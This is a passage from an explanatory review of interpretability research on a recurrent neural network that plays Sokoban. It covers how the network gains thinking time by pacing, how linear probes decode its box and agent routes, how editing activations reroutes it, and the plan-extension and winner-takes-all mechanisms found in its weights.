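The agent can also get extra time without a forced pause, by moving in a cycle that returns it to the same state without touching a box. This lowers its score but gives the network more ticks. In one level that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe, the agent goes down, up, down, up and down again before it pushes anything, and then solves the level. When they give it six thinking steps first, it heads straight for the first box and plays the same solution.

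Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found 13,702 of these cycles in the medium validation levels, after removing redundant ones. Most began within the first five steps of an episode. If the agent paces to gain time, a forced pause should make pacing unnecessary, and six thinking steps at the start did remove about 75% of the early cycles. (For DRC(1,1) the figure was about 60%.)

They then replaced each cycle of N steps, wherever it occurred, with N thinking steps. In 82% of cases, no new cycle began during the following N steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then passed through exactly the same states as before for at least 30 steps, the median length of a solution. A thinking step is therefore a close substitute for a step of pacing, even in the middle of a level, where a start-up delay can't be the explanation.

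This still doesn't show that the pacing is deliberate. Training might have reinforced pacing because it gains time, or the agent might pace because its plan isn't ready and it doesn't yet favor any direction. Extra computation would end the pacing either way. In a better test, reported in the revised paper, the group retrained agents with an additional action that does nothing and carries a smaller penalty than a move. The agents used it in place of pacing. If the pacing had been useless, training should have removed it without replacing it with another penalized delay.

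Another test in the revised paper measured how fast the plan improves by tracking the F1 score of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations to predict which way the boxes would later move. F1 combines the share of predicted moves that are correct with the share of actual moves that the probe predicts. On hard levels, F1 rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. On medium levels, it rose by 1.40 and 0.84 points per step, respectively.

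For the medium levels, the comparison used steps from the same stage of the episode in levels where the agent wasn't pacing. Matching the stage doesn't make the levels equally hard. If the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, some of the difference may arise because a poor plan has more room to improve. The result still fits the view of Taufeeque and colleagues that the policy seeks extra computation when it needs it.

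Calling the pacing "deliberate" is probably still too strong. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the agent was currently in a cycle, and it reached an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. They concluded that the network doesn't seem to represent whether it is pacing. Training can make pacing more likely where it helps, even without such a representation.

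*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a theoretical account of when training would produce thinking actions, which change the agent's internal state in a way that improves its later choice of a real action. In its model, such actions emerge only if the policy that training starts from already contains useful sub-policies for them to trigger. Pacing is similar to a thinking action, so the theory suggests that extra ticks had to improve the Sokoban network's play before it could learn to pace for them. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the network then gets better at pacing at the right times, which might partly explain why forced pauses help less on medium levels late in training.

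Agents can also plan while they walk. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) compared recurrent Sokoban agents with two and four layers, each running its layers once per move. Probes detected a more complete plan in the four-layer agent at the start, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves, and the two played almost equally well. An agent that has to cross the board to reach its first box can finish planning on the way. The risk of acting on an unfinished plan is greatest when a push that looks good is available right at the start.

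### Habits that look like plans

Psychologists have a similar problem telling planning from habit in people and animals. Their best-known test is the two-step task, which *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes in detail. A participant chooses between two options, each of which leads to one of two second-stage states, its usual one 70% of the time and the other 30%. The participant then makes a second choice, which may win money, and the chances of winning drift slowly during the session.

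The strategies lead to different choices after rare transitions. Suppose that the left option usually leads to state A and the right option to state B. A participant chooses left, lands in B, and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because that action came before the win. A learner with a model of the task switches to the right option, because it is more likely to lead back to B.

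Wang and colleagues (2016, 2018) found model-based choices in recurrent networks trained by model-free reinforcement learning. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* explains that this training adjusts the network's weights using gradients from a whole batch of episodes. The network's memory can then track what has recently been rewarded within an episode. Guez and colleagues cite the 2018 paper to support the idea that general recurrent networks can learn model-based behaviour.

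But a habit can produce the same choices. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) used simulations to show that model-free strategies can look model-based under certain conditions. For example, an agent might learn the rule "if B has recently given rewards, choose right". After the lucky win in B, it switches to the right option just as a planner would, but without computing where either option leads. The rule requires only a representation of where the recent rewards were, which a recurrent network's memory can easily supply.

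Experimenters can rule out this habit by occasionally reversing the transitions, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. Once the left option starts leading mostly to B, the old rule gives the wrong answer, while a planner that has detected the change will choose left. However, a more complex habit could still work if a cue announces each reversal, as in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*. A table with four entries, one for each combination of cue and rewarded state, would be enough to choose the correct option every time.

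Success on unseen Sokoban levels rules out a table of that kind, but neither that nor the seven-box result rules out habits that respond to reusable features. Sokoban does have a clear advantage over the original two-step task as a test of planning. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found in simulations that planning doesn't improve performance in the two-step task, so training an agent only on reward does little to encourage planning there. In Sokoban, an agent that doesn't anticipate a blocked corridor can fail the level.

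The gain from extra thinking time is harder to explain as habit, because a fixed rule from picture to action would give the same answer before and after a pause. Thinking steps can also replace cycles, which shows that the network keeps computing later in the episode. The network could still be applying local rules repeatedly, as in filling dead ends, or extracting more complicated features of the current board, as a deeper network would.

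The correction of early pushes looks the most like lookahead of these behaviours, because the extra time changes a move whose harm appears only later and involves another box. But a signal such as "another box must use this corridor" might take many ticks to spread across the board, which would produce the same correction without the network comparing two plans. The retraining with a no-op that carries little penalty shows that the extra time benefits the agent, however the network uses it.

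The transition reversal has no obvious Sokoban version that would show from behaviour alone whether the agent plans. Experimenters could change the rules, for instance by letting the agent pull boxes, but DRC(3,3) trained with one set of rules and had no reason to learn to adapt to another. It might fail because it relies on habits, or because it plans with knowledge of the old rules fixed in its weights. To tell these apart, researchers have to find the plan in the activations and see how changing it affects the agent's moves.

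## Decoding the plan and changing it

If DRC(3,3) plans its pushes, its activations should contain some record of the plan before it moves. Bush and colleagues looked for this record in their own copy of the network, trained for 250 million steps on unfiltered levels. It solves 97.3% of unseen ones. Its input is a code for the contents of each square instead of an image, and omits the surrounding wall, so each layer's cell state is an 8×8 grid with 32 numbers per square.

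### Linear probes and what they can miss

To train a linear probe, researchers keep the network fixed, record its activations, and fit a simple classifier that predicts some fact from them. The probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights of the same length. The prediction is the answer with the highest score. A probe can only add up weighted activations, so if it predicts well, the network probably already holds the information in a simple form.

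Sometimes the probe computes the fact itself, because the fact is easy to infer from the board. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw observation and comparing scores. A more serious weakness is that a network can hold information it never uses. For example, its convolutions might record how many walls surround each square, and a probe could decode this even if no move depended on it. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that to show the network uses some information, researchers need to edit the activations until the probe's output changes, then check that the behaviour changes to match.

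Chung, Niekum and Krueger faced a related problem in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). They trained models to predict an agent's next five actions from its internal state, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. This is a strict test, since a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each action right would pass only 59% of the time. They compared four agents. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, MuZero with a handcrafted search and Thinker with one it learns. DRC served as the implicit planner, and the fourth agent, which they call IMPALA after its training algorithm, does not plan.

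The internal states of MuZero and Thinker improved the predictions by similar amounts, which is unsurprising because these agents tend to follow the plans they compute. The results for DRC and the non-planning agent were harder to interpret. Their hidden states might store plans, or might only represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw state. The second explanation would apply even to an agent with no plan, so predicting an agent's actions from its hidden states isn't enough to show that it plans.

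### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues started from the more specific hypothesis that the network stores its plan square by square. They expected this because Sokoban's rules are local, since what happens to a square depends on its neighbours, and because the network's activations keep the layout of the board. They gave every square two labels. One is the side from which the agent will next enter the square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label is up, down, left, right or never.

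The researchers can only assign these labels after the episode ends, because the labels depend on everything the agent does afterward. The labels also change during play. For example, once a box has left a square for the last time, that square's push label becomes "never".

The smallest probes, 1×1 probes, take as input only the 32 numbers at the square they are predicting. With five possible answers, a 1×1 probe has 160 weights, and it uses the same weights at every square. A 3×3 probe also takes in the numbers at the surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from different levels.

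Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which computes an F1 score for each of the five answers and averages them with equal weight. Averaging the per-answer scores that they publish gives the following results for the second layer:

| Probe | Box pushes | Agent's route |
|---|---|---|
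| 1×1 on activations | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 1×1 on raw observation | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 3×3 on activations | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 3×3 on raw observation | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The 1×1 baseline is very weak because its only input is what one square holds, such as a wall, a box or a target. The 3×3 baseline is fairer, and it still scores far below the probes on activations. Including neighbouring squares improves those probes only slightly, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at that square. However, the 3×3 baseline is still a linear classifier with a small window, and a deep network trained to predict pushes from the whole board might do much better. The comparison rules out the probe finding the routes by itself, but it doesn't show how the network finds them.

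The network's plan is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves such as "left, left, up". Bush and colleagues tested for a list by training probes on an entire layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the 1×1 probes, but beat their baseline by only a small margin. The map gives the order of pushes along one box's route, but it may not specify which box goes first.

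The network does seem to hold some information about that order. Taufeeque and colleagues trained other probes to identify the next box the agent will move and the next target it will fill. On hard levels, these probes reached F1 scores of 74.2% and 54.3%, respectively.

### How the routes form

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded pushes as arrows, they mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The network often had a complete solution within the first few moves. Its box routes contained far fewer mistakes than its agent routes, where most errors were in the stretches of walking between pushes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network computes the box routes first and then fits the agent's movements around them.

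They also decoded the plan tick by tick in handmade levels where the routes are easy to follow. In some examples a route grows from a box towards a target, and in others it grows backwards from a target towards a box. Sometimes a route growing from a box meets one growing from a target. Several routes can grow during the same tick because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every square at once, whereas a conventional search program extends one position at a time.

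Bush and colleagues say this resembles parallelized bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time. This method suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets provide obvious places to begin. If a route grows at a steady speed, working from both ends also halves the number of ticks needed, which would be useful to an agent that has only three ticks before its first move.

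Some routes change before the agent acts on them. In one level, the plan after the first tick sends a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This can't work because the box would block the corridor, so the agent couldn't get behind it to push it along the next stretch. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaces the short one. In another level, two boxes have routes to the same target for the first three ticks. During the next two ticks, one box's route switches to a different target, leaving the shared target to the box that can't reach any other.

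Bush and colleagues take these revisions as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, which is one of their conditions for planning. The revisions show that the network's computation is sensitive to consequences of a push that extend beyond the next square. But the decoded arrows only show one route replacing another. A network that predicted the outcome of the first route and rejected it would produce this pattern, and so would one with a local rule that erases arrows wherever the agent can't stand behind the box.

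Changing the walls mid-episode helps show what makes the network revise its plan. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found another route in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it switched to the shortcut in three examples and kept the longer route in two. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops working on them. A procedure that kept comparing routes by length should have taken every shortcut, so these results are more consistent with a network that repairs broken routes than with one that constantly looks for improvements. However, the researchers handpicked these ten examples, so they can't settle the question.

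The routes also form in levels very unlike those in training. With five or six boxes, the network still connects boxes to targets, which helps to explain why agents of this kind can solve levels with extra boxes. It also forms routes on boards without the agent, where no box can be pushed. In some of these levels the plan later fades completely, and Bush and colleagues have no explanation for this.

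Taufeeque and colleagues also saw a decoded route change during an episode, but they looked for evidence that the network represents several plans at once and chooses between them, and found none. If it did, it should hold an estimate of how good each plan is. Probes given a whole layer as input explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in the critic's overall value estimate. This is probably weak evidence of comparison, because the number of steps remaining almost determines the value, and a probe can estimate that number by counting the squares on the agent's planned path.

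Probes that saw one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2% of the variance, and the researchers found no pattern in the probes' output that matched the values of different plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't meet their definition of search. A linear probe could miss a value that the network stores in a more complicated form, so this is only moderate evidence against search.

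### Plans improve over extra ticks

To see what the network does with thinking time, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan after each of the 15 ticks. Macro F1 rose with each label and in all three layers. The labels record what the agent later does, so a rising score means that the decoded plan is getting closer to the agent's eventual behaviour. The rise alone doesn't show that the plan is getting better, since a network gradually settling on a bad plan would produce the same result.

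Another set of handmade levels links the growth of the plan to success. In each level, the agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target. That target lies at the only entrance to a corridor, so the push would cut the agent off from another box and target at the far end. The researchers made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths: 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. The agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps, respectively, to solve at least half of the levels of each length.

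The decoded plans suggest why longer corridors take more time. In the longest ones, the agent at first plans to push the nearby box onto the target, while a path for the agent grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. When this path reaches the entrance, the plan for the nearby box changes, and the agent pushes it out of the way instead. Every four extra squares of corridor require about one more thinking step, or three ticks, so the path seems to grow by a little over one square per tick. This rate is a rough estimate from four coarse thresholds. Such gradual growth would explain why the agent sometimes pushes its first box too early, before the path has reached the entrance.

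Taufeeque and colleagues found similar growth in their network, where both the F1 score and the length of the decoded plan increased during thinking steps. Their probes also help explain pacing. On hard levels, the F1 score for box directions was 51.1% when the agent began to pace, compared with 68.1% at matched moments when it wasn't pacing. The plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during pacing, compared with 1.37 otherwise. The agent therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor, and a poor plan has more room to improve, which may partly explain the faster growth.

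### Harder levels and a different game

The handmade levels are simple, and Taufeeque and colleagues objected that most don't require long-term planning. They trained and tested their own probes on the hard Boxoban levels, leaving out the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming. Each probe took 192 numbers per square as input, including the cell state and output of all three layers. The probes reached F1 scores of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for the agent's directions. These scores pool all the answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the macro F1 scores of Bush and colleagues.

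The box probe correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which is a long horizon given that the median solution to an unfiltered training level takes only 30 moves. But the probe only has to predict which direction the next box to leave a given square will go, not when it will move. The 90% figure also counts only moves that the agent made, so predicting pushes that never happened lowers F1 but not this figure.

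Sokoban suits the network unusually well because the network's memory has the same shape as the board. Bush and colleagues therefore also tried their method on a DRC(3,3) that they had trained on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a randomly generated 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. When the agent eats a power pill, the ghosts flee and it can eat them for the next 20 turns. Like Sokoban, the game takes place on a grid, but the moving ghosts make the distant future much less predictable.

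The label that had worked for the agent's route in Sokoban mostly failed here. The researchers got better results after limiting it to the next 16 steps. A 1×1 probe could then predict fairly well which squares the agent would visit, but predicting the direction of travel required a 3×3 probe. They couldn't determine whether the network stores only the visits at each square or also stores the directions, spread over neighbouring squares.

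The decoded squares usually formed connected paths, often leading to a power pill or a ghost the agent could eat. Large parts of these paths changed as the game went on. This looks like planning towards a nearby goal, whereas the Sokoban plans extend to the end of the level. Bush and colleagues call the results preliminary. They tried several labels before finding ones that worked. They also report no interventions for this game, so it's unclear whether the agent uses the decoded paths.

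### Rerouting the agent and its boxes

In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues did test whether the agent uses the decoded plan. A probe's weights for an answer, such as "left", are also a direction in the space of activations, and moving the activations in that direction raises the score for "left". To make the network represent answer $k$ at a square, they added those weights to the cell state there:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

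The researchers did this in two sets of 200 handmade levels, each with 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections. In the first set, the agent can reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally takes the short one. They added the vector for "never" to every square of the short path at every step. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long path until the agent stepped there. In the second set, three boxes stand beside targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. They made the corresponding edits in these levels with the box-push vectors.

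An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, the researchers made the same edits with random vectors of similar length. The table shows how often each kind of edit succeeded:

| Edited layer | Agent, probe vectors | Agent, random vectors | Box, probe vectors | Box, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
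| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. One likely reason is that there are only two routes, and almost any strong disturbance along the short one may push the agent onto the other. Results for the agent's path also varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of random vectors, so some sets must have rerouted the agent often and others hardly ever. The clearest result is therefore for boxes in the third layer, where probe vectors succeeded 80.6% of the time and random vectors almost never did.

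The decoded plans changed along with the behaviour. In the examples they show, Bush and colleagues marked a direction on only one square of the long route, but four steps later the decoded plan followed that route well beyond the marked square. The network had evidently extended the edited plan by itself. This is stronger evidence than the change in behaviour alone, because an edit that only triggered a different move probably wouldn't produce a connected route.

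The strength of the edit also mattered. Multiplying the vectors by too small a factor didn't change the plan, and too large a factor lowered the success rate, probably because the activations no longer resembled those the network normally produces.

Another experiment used edits to improve the agent's play. The researchers built 200 more levels in which an obvious push blocks a corridor. The agent solved none of them without time to think first, but most of them with it. One edit marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would later enter, as if the path planned backward from the far end had already reached it. Another marked the nearby box to be pushed out of the way. With either edit, the agent could solve levels it otherwise failed, still without time to think.

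The first version is especially informative because it edits only a later step of the agent's path but changes what the agent does with a box now, which fits the definition of lookahead. It worked very well in the second layer, where marking the box did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, marking the box worked much better than marking the entrance. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between routes in the second layer or between the second and third, and that the third layer then updates the box routes without checking for conflicts again.

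### Smaller edits on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues wanted an edit that would work at any step of a difficult level. Adding a fixed vector raises the probe's score by the same amount whatever the score was before, which may be too little at one square and too much at another. They instead chose a target score $\alpha$ and made the smallest change to the activations that reaches it:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

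Here $h$ is the original list of activations and $p$ is the probe's weights for the desired direction. If $\alpha$ is 30 and the current score $p \cdot h$ is 12, the edit moves the activations along $p$ just far enough to raise the score by 18. If the score is already 35, the edit does nothing. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions and for "no visit" to zero, so that the network wouldn't hold contradictory instructions at the same square.

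They then measured how often an edit changed the next move as intended. The average score covers all three alternative directions, including pushes that would obviously make the level unsolvable. Edits toward such pushes often failed, so they also computed a best-case score, which counts a success if at least one of the three directions works without causing an obvious deadlock.

| Edited information | Average | Best case |
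|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case scores are much higher partly because they allow three attempts. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87% of the time. For the agent's direction, the same calculation gives about 20%. The actual best-case scores are close to these figures, so they aren't enough to show that deadlocks caused most of the failures. The average of 49.3% is the safer measure, and it's still substantial for edits at single squares on hard levels.

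The network often abandoned an imposed plan once the edits stopped. In one nearly empty level, the agent followed four edited pushes and then left the researchers' route for a shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues think this happens partly because they edited only the current square of the box or agent, so the activations at other squares still encoded the old plan. This might also explain some of the failed edits. The switch to a different route also shows that the network keeps recomputing its plan during play instead of replaying a fixed sequence of moves.

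### Why the studies disagree about the agent's route

Both studies found that the box plan affects behaviour, but their results for the agent's own route differ sharply. Editing the planned route succeeded more than 90% of the time in one study and 7.1% of the time in the other. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their networks for eight times as long, but differences between the experiments are more likely explanations.

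In the handmade levels, the agent has to choose between two paths before it reaches any box, so the box plan is consistent with both. On a hard level, the agent's next step usually depends on which box it is about to push and from which side. Editing only the agent's direction then conflicts with the box plan. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this idea in simple levels of their own. When the agent had two equally good paths around a single box, editing its direction only at the first step was enough to determine which path it took. In levels with more possible routes, editing the box directions steered the agent more effectively. They concluded that the agent follows its box directions when it has them and uses its own planned directions as secondary guidance.

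The size of the edits probably also matters. Bush and colleagues marked every square of the short path as "never" and repeated this at each step, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the agent's current square. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" marks and edited only the direction, their success rate fell much more for the agent's path than for box routes. They infer that the agent finds its way largely by avoiding squares it has marked as off its path. If so, changing one arrow should have little effect on where the agent walks, but a larger effect on where it pushes a box.

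The two groups also labelled the agent's route differently, one by how the agent enters each square and the other by how it leaves. Bush and colleagues tried both and found that their 1×1 probes decoded the direction of entry moderately better. Vectors for the direction of exit may therefore be a less accurate description of what the network stores, which would make edits based on them less effective. Nobody has run both methods on the same network and levels, so it's hard to tell how much each difference contributes.

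Despite the disagreement, the results of both studies suggest that the network plans mainly in terms of box movements, and that the agent's path follows from these except when the agent can choose freely where to walk. That would also explain why the probes in both studies decode box pushes more accurately than the agent's route.

### An attempt at rediscovery by AI agents

In October 2026, an experiment on automated research provided a check on these findings. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of six AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether such networks form internal plans and how the plans guide behaviour. The agents ran on models from three companies, had no web access, and worked in a shared environment called Station, where they could run experiments and publish papers for one another. Chung also co-wrote the original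 study by Bush and colleagues.

Du and Chung divided the original findings into 11 parts: four about probing, four about how plans form, and three about interventions. A part counted as rediscovered only if the agents' final report stated it and gave evidence for it. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 parts, or 75.8%. Two other automated research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, often because early on they chose unsuitable things to probe for. An AI model did the grading, but its majority verdicts matched one original author's on 64 of 66 judgments.

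The agents recovered the probing results most reliably but did not find the bidirectional planning. Their rediscoveries are not fully independent, because the 2025 paper may have been in the underlying models' training data. Even so, the agents had to produce their evidence from the network itself, so the basic finding that the network stores a decodable plan seems easy to reproduce.

The research agents' failure to find the bidirectional pattern is only weak evidence against it, since Du and Chung found that the agents generally struggled to develop their early results into deeper explanations. But the original evidence for the pattern consists of selected pictures of routes growing in handmade levels, with no measurement of how often they grow from each end. A better test is to look in the network's weights for parts that would extend a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target.

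## The planning algorithm found in the weights

Decoded arrows can't show how the network finds its routes, because many procedures could produce the same arrows. The weights are better evidence because they determine what the network computes on every level. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the DRC(3,3) that the group had trained for its 2024 paper. They found some weights that extend a route forwards from a box and others that extend it backwards from a target. Taufeeque and colleagues published a revised version at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

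The network marks a few squares near each box and target with a direction of travel. It then extends these marks into paths, one square at a time, until they reach a wall, a box or a target. If a path reaches a dead end, its marks fade, starting from the blocked end. When two directions compete at a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

### Channels that hold routes

Each of the three layers passes on 32 channels, which makes 96 in total. The researchers inspected all of them and sorted them by what a strong activation at a square seemed to mean:

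| Group | What a strong activation marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The direction in which a box will leave the square | 20 |
| Agent movement | The direction in which the agent will leave the square | 10 |
| Combined path | Two or more of these directions together | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's next move | 8 |
| Entities | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unlabelled | Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

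The first three groups are the path channels, 59 in all. The probes in earlier studies had been adding up information from these channels.

The channels take some care to read. Many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so the researchers had to estimate an offset for each one. Their signs also vary. For example, one of the main channels for pushing boxes down marks those pushes with negative numbers.

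To check the labels, they tried to predict each channel's activations with a linear regression. For box-movement channels, the predicted and real activations had an average correlation of 66% when the regression used both the current board and the moves that the agent and boxes later made. With only the current board, the correlation was 21%. These channels therefore carry a lot of information about future moves that isn't directly visible on the board. For the entity channels, the correlation fell only from 77% to 71% without the future moves, as their label implies.

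Single channels were a good unit of analysis. For their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a larger set of features in the hope that each feature has one clear meaning. All the interpretable features they found already existed as single channels, and the channels predicted the agent's next action more accurately.

### How the weights draw a route

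A kernel is the small grid of weights through which one channel influences another. The encoder has no nonlinearity, so the researchers could merge its two convolutions with the first convolution of a recurrent layer into one 9×9 kernel that acts directly on the picture. The kernels for box movement produce the first pieces of a route. A box activates squares ahead of it in the channel's direction, and a target activates squares on the side from which a box would arrive. In the box-right channel, these are squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target.

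Linear plan extension kernels then lengthen each piece by one square in the same direction. Some extend it forwards, so that "push right from here" activates the next square to the right, and others extend it backwards. Turn plan extension kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from right to down. Their weights are smaller, so the network tends to continue straight and turns only when the straight route stops growing.

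Extension would continue past its goal if nothing stopped it. At a target, the extension kernels add activation to the target's own square, and the encoder and the entity channels cancel it with a negative contribution. Similar negative contributions stop a route at walls and next to boxes.

An invented example shows how these parts work together. Number the squares of a corridor from 0 to 6, with a box on square 0, a target on square 6, and room for the agent to stand to the left of the box. The box must be pushed right from each of squares 0 to 5. Suppose the encoder puts a 1 in the box-right channel at squares 0 and 5. On each tick, any open square between them that still holds 0 takes 0.8 times the value of a positive neighbour:

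| Tick | Square 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |

The two pieces meet after two ticks. Starting from the box alone would take five.

Now square 3 is a wall and holds −1. Under one added rule, a square with a positive value switches to 0.8 times any negative value next to it.

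| Tick | Square 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (wall) | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | −1 | −0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.64 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.64 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.64 |
| 5 | −0.51 | −0.64 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.64 |

Both pieces grow until they touch the wall, and then the negative value travels back along them. By tick 5, the channel no longer favours pushing the box right, so another route can replace that one if it exists.

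The real network sums weighted inputs from many channels and passes them through gates, so its numbers change less neatly, but one square per tick is a reasonable approximation. On a 20×20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw routes extend 7 to 10 squares from both the box and the target within the first four steps (12 ticks).

### Dead ends and rival routes

In the real network, the same kernels both extend and prune routes, so the network needed no separate mechanism for backtracking. A backward kernel passes on the value at the end of a route, so a positive value extends the route towards the box and a negative value erases it in the same direction. Forward kernels do the same in the opposite direction.

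*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, gives an example in which a route with several stretches runs into a wall. Negative activation spreads back from the wall over the following steps. When the researchers removed this activation, the agent ignored the wall.

They also tested this more widely by making the negative value at the end of a route positive and checking whether the neighbouring square on the route then kept its activation. It did in 85% of cases for channels that hold distant plans, but in only 49% for channels that hold imminent ones. The researchers say the second figure is lower because negative values in the imminent channels also do other jobs, including choosing between directions. That's plausible, but the evidence for backtracking is still much better for distant plans.

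Sometimes a box has two equally good routes to its target. In one of the researchers' levels, it can go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are visible in the activations during the first step, and the box's square has similar values for "down" and "right". The kernels between the direction channels make each direction strengthen itself and weaken the others, which the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism.

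For instance, suppose "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and on each tick both values grow by half and lose the other's previous value, with a floor of zero. Over three ticks, "down" goes to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.68, while "right" goes to 0.15 and then stays at 0. A small initial lead therefore settles the choice within two ticks. In the real level, "down" wins because its self-strengthening weight is slightly larger. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. This is good causal evidence that these kernels select the route, although the level was built to show this effect.

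### Two boxes crossing one square

A map with one arrow per square can't represent a solution in which two boxes cross the same square in different directions. Suppose one box must move right across a square 5 steps from now and another must move down across it 20 steps from now. The winner-takes-all mechanism would erase one of these moves.

The network avoids this by having separate short-term and long-term channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover roughly steps 10 to 50. The measure of their accuracy is AUC, the probability that a square where the move will happen has a stronger activation than a square where it won't. Short-term channels scored above 95% for the next 10 steps, and long-term channels scored close to or above 95% for later steps.

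The researchers examined the transfer from long-term to short-term channels by averaging activations over squares that a box left first in some other direction and later down. The long-term "down" channels were active well before the first move, while the short-term ones became active only after it, once "down" was the next move from that square. An input gate controls most of this transfer. The winner-takes-all kernels connect only short-term channels, so the long-term channels can store a later move without it competing with the next one.

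### From the box's route to the agent's move

The box routes also determine most of the agent's route. To push a box down, the agent must stand one square above it, so one of the agent-down channels copies a box-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent-movement channels then use their own extension kernels to connect the agent to the box. Four channels pick out the next move at the agent's square, and four more spread that move across the whole board, where the final fully connected layer reads it.

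This wiring explains why, in the group's probe experiments, editing box directions affected behaviour much more than editing the agent's directions did. The agent's route is partly copied from the box directions, so editing the copy leaves the original unchanged.

### Tests of the account

The researchers tested whether the path channels hold the plan by erasing the channels' memory. At each step, they ran the network on the previous picture from a blank state and used the result to replace what a group of channels had accumulated. This left the channels with only what the network could compute in three ticks.

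Erasing the 59 path channels this way cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of this gap could come from the number of channels erased, but erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels evidently store most of the useful information that the network carries from one move to the next. The 10.5% drop shows that the other channels, which the account doesn't cover, also store some.

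A related test located this memory within the recurrent layers. Replacing the LSTM's cell state with its average at the start of each step reduced performance by only 21%, and doing the same to the forget gate reduced it by less than 3%. Replacing the layers' outputs stopped the network from solving any levels. The network therefore carries most of its plan in the outputs that feed back into the next tick, not in the cell state.

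The group then edited channels according to their labels on 10,000 moves and recorded how often the agent could be redirected to a different action:

| Edited channels | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread across the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |

The scores near 100% are weak evidence of planning, because those channels come immediately before the action. The box score is the important one, but it is only slightly higher than the best-case score of 82.5% for the group's earlier probes, and the margins of error overlap. The score for agent movement improved substantially from 20.7%. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to moves on which the agent was pushing a box, when the agent channels have little influence.

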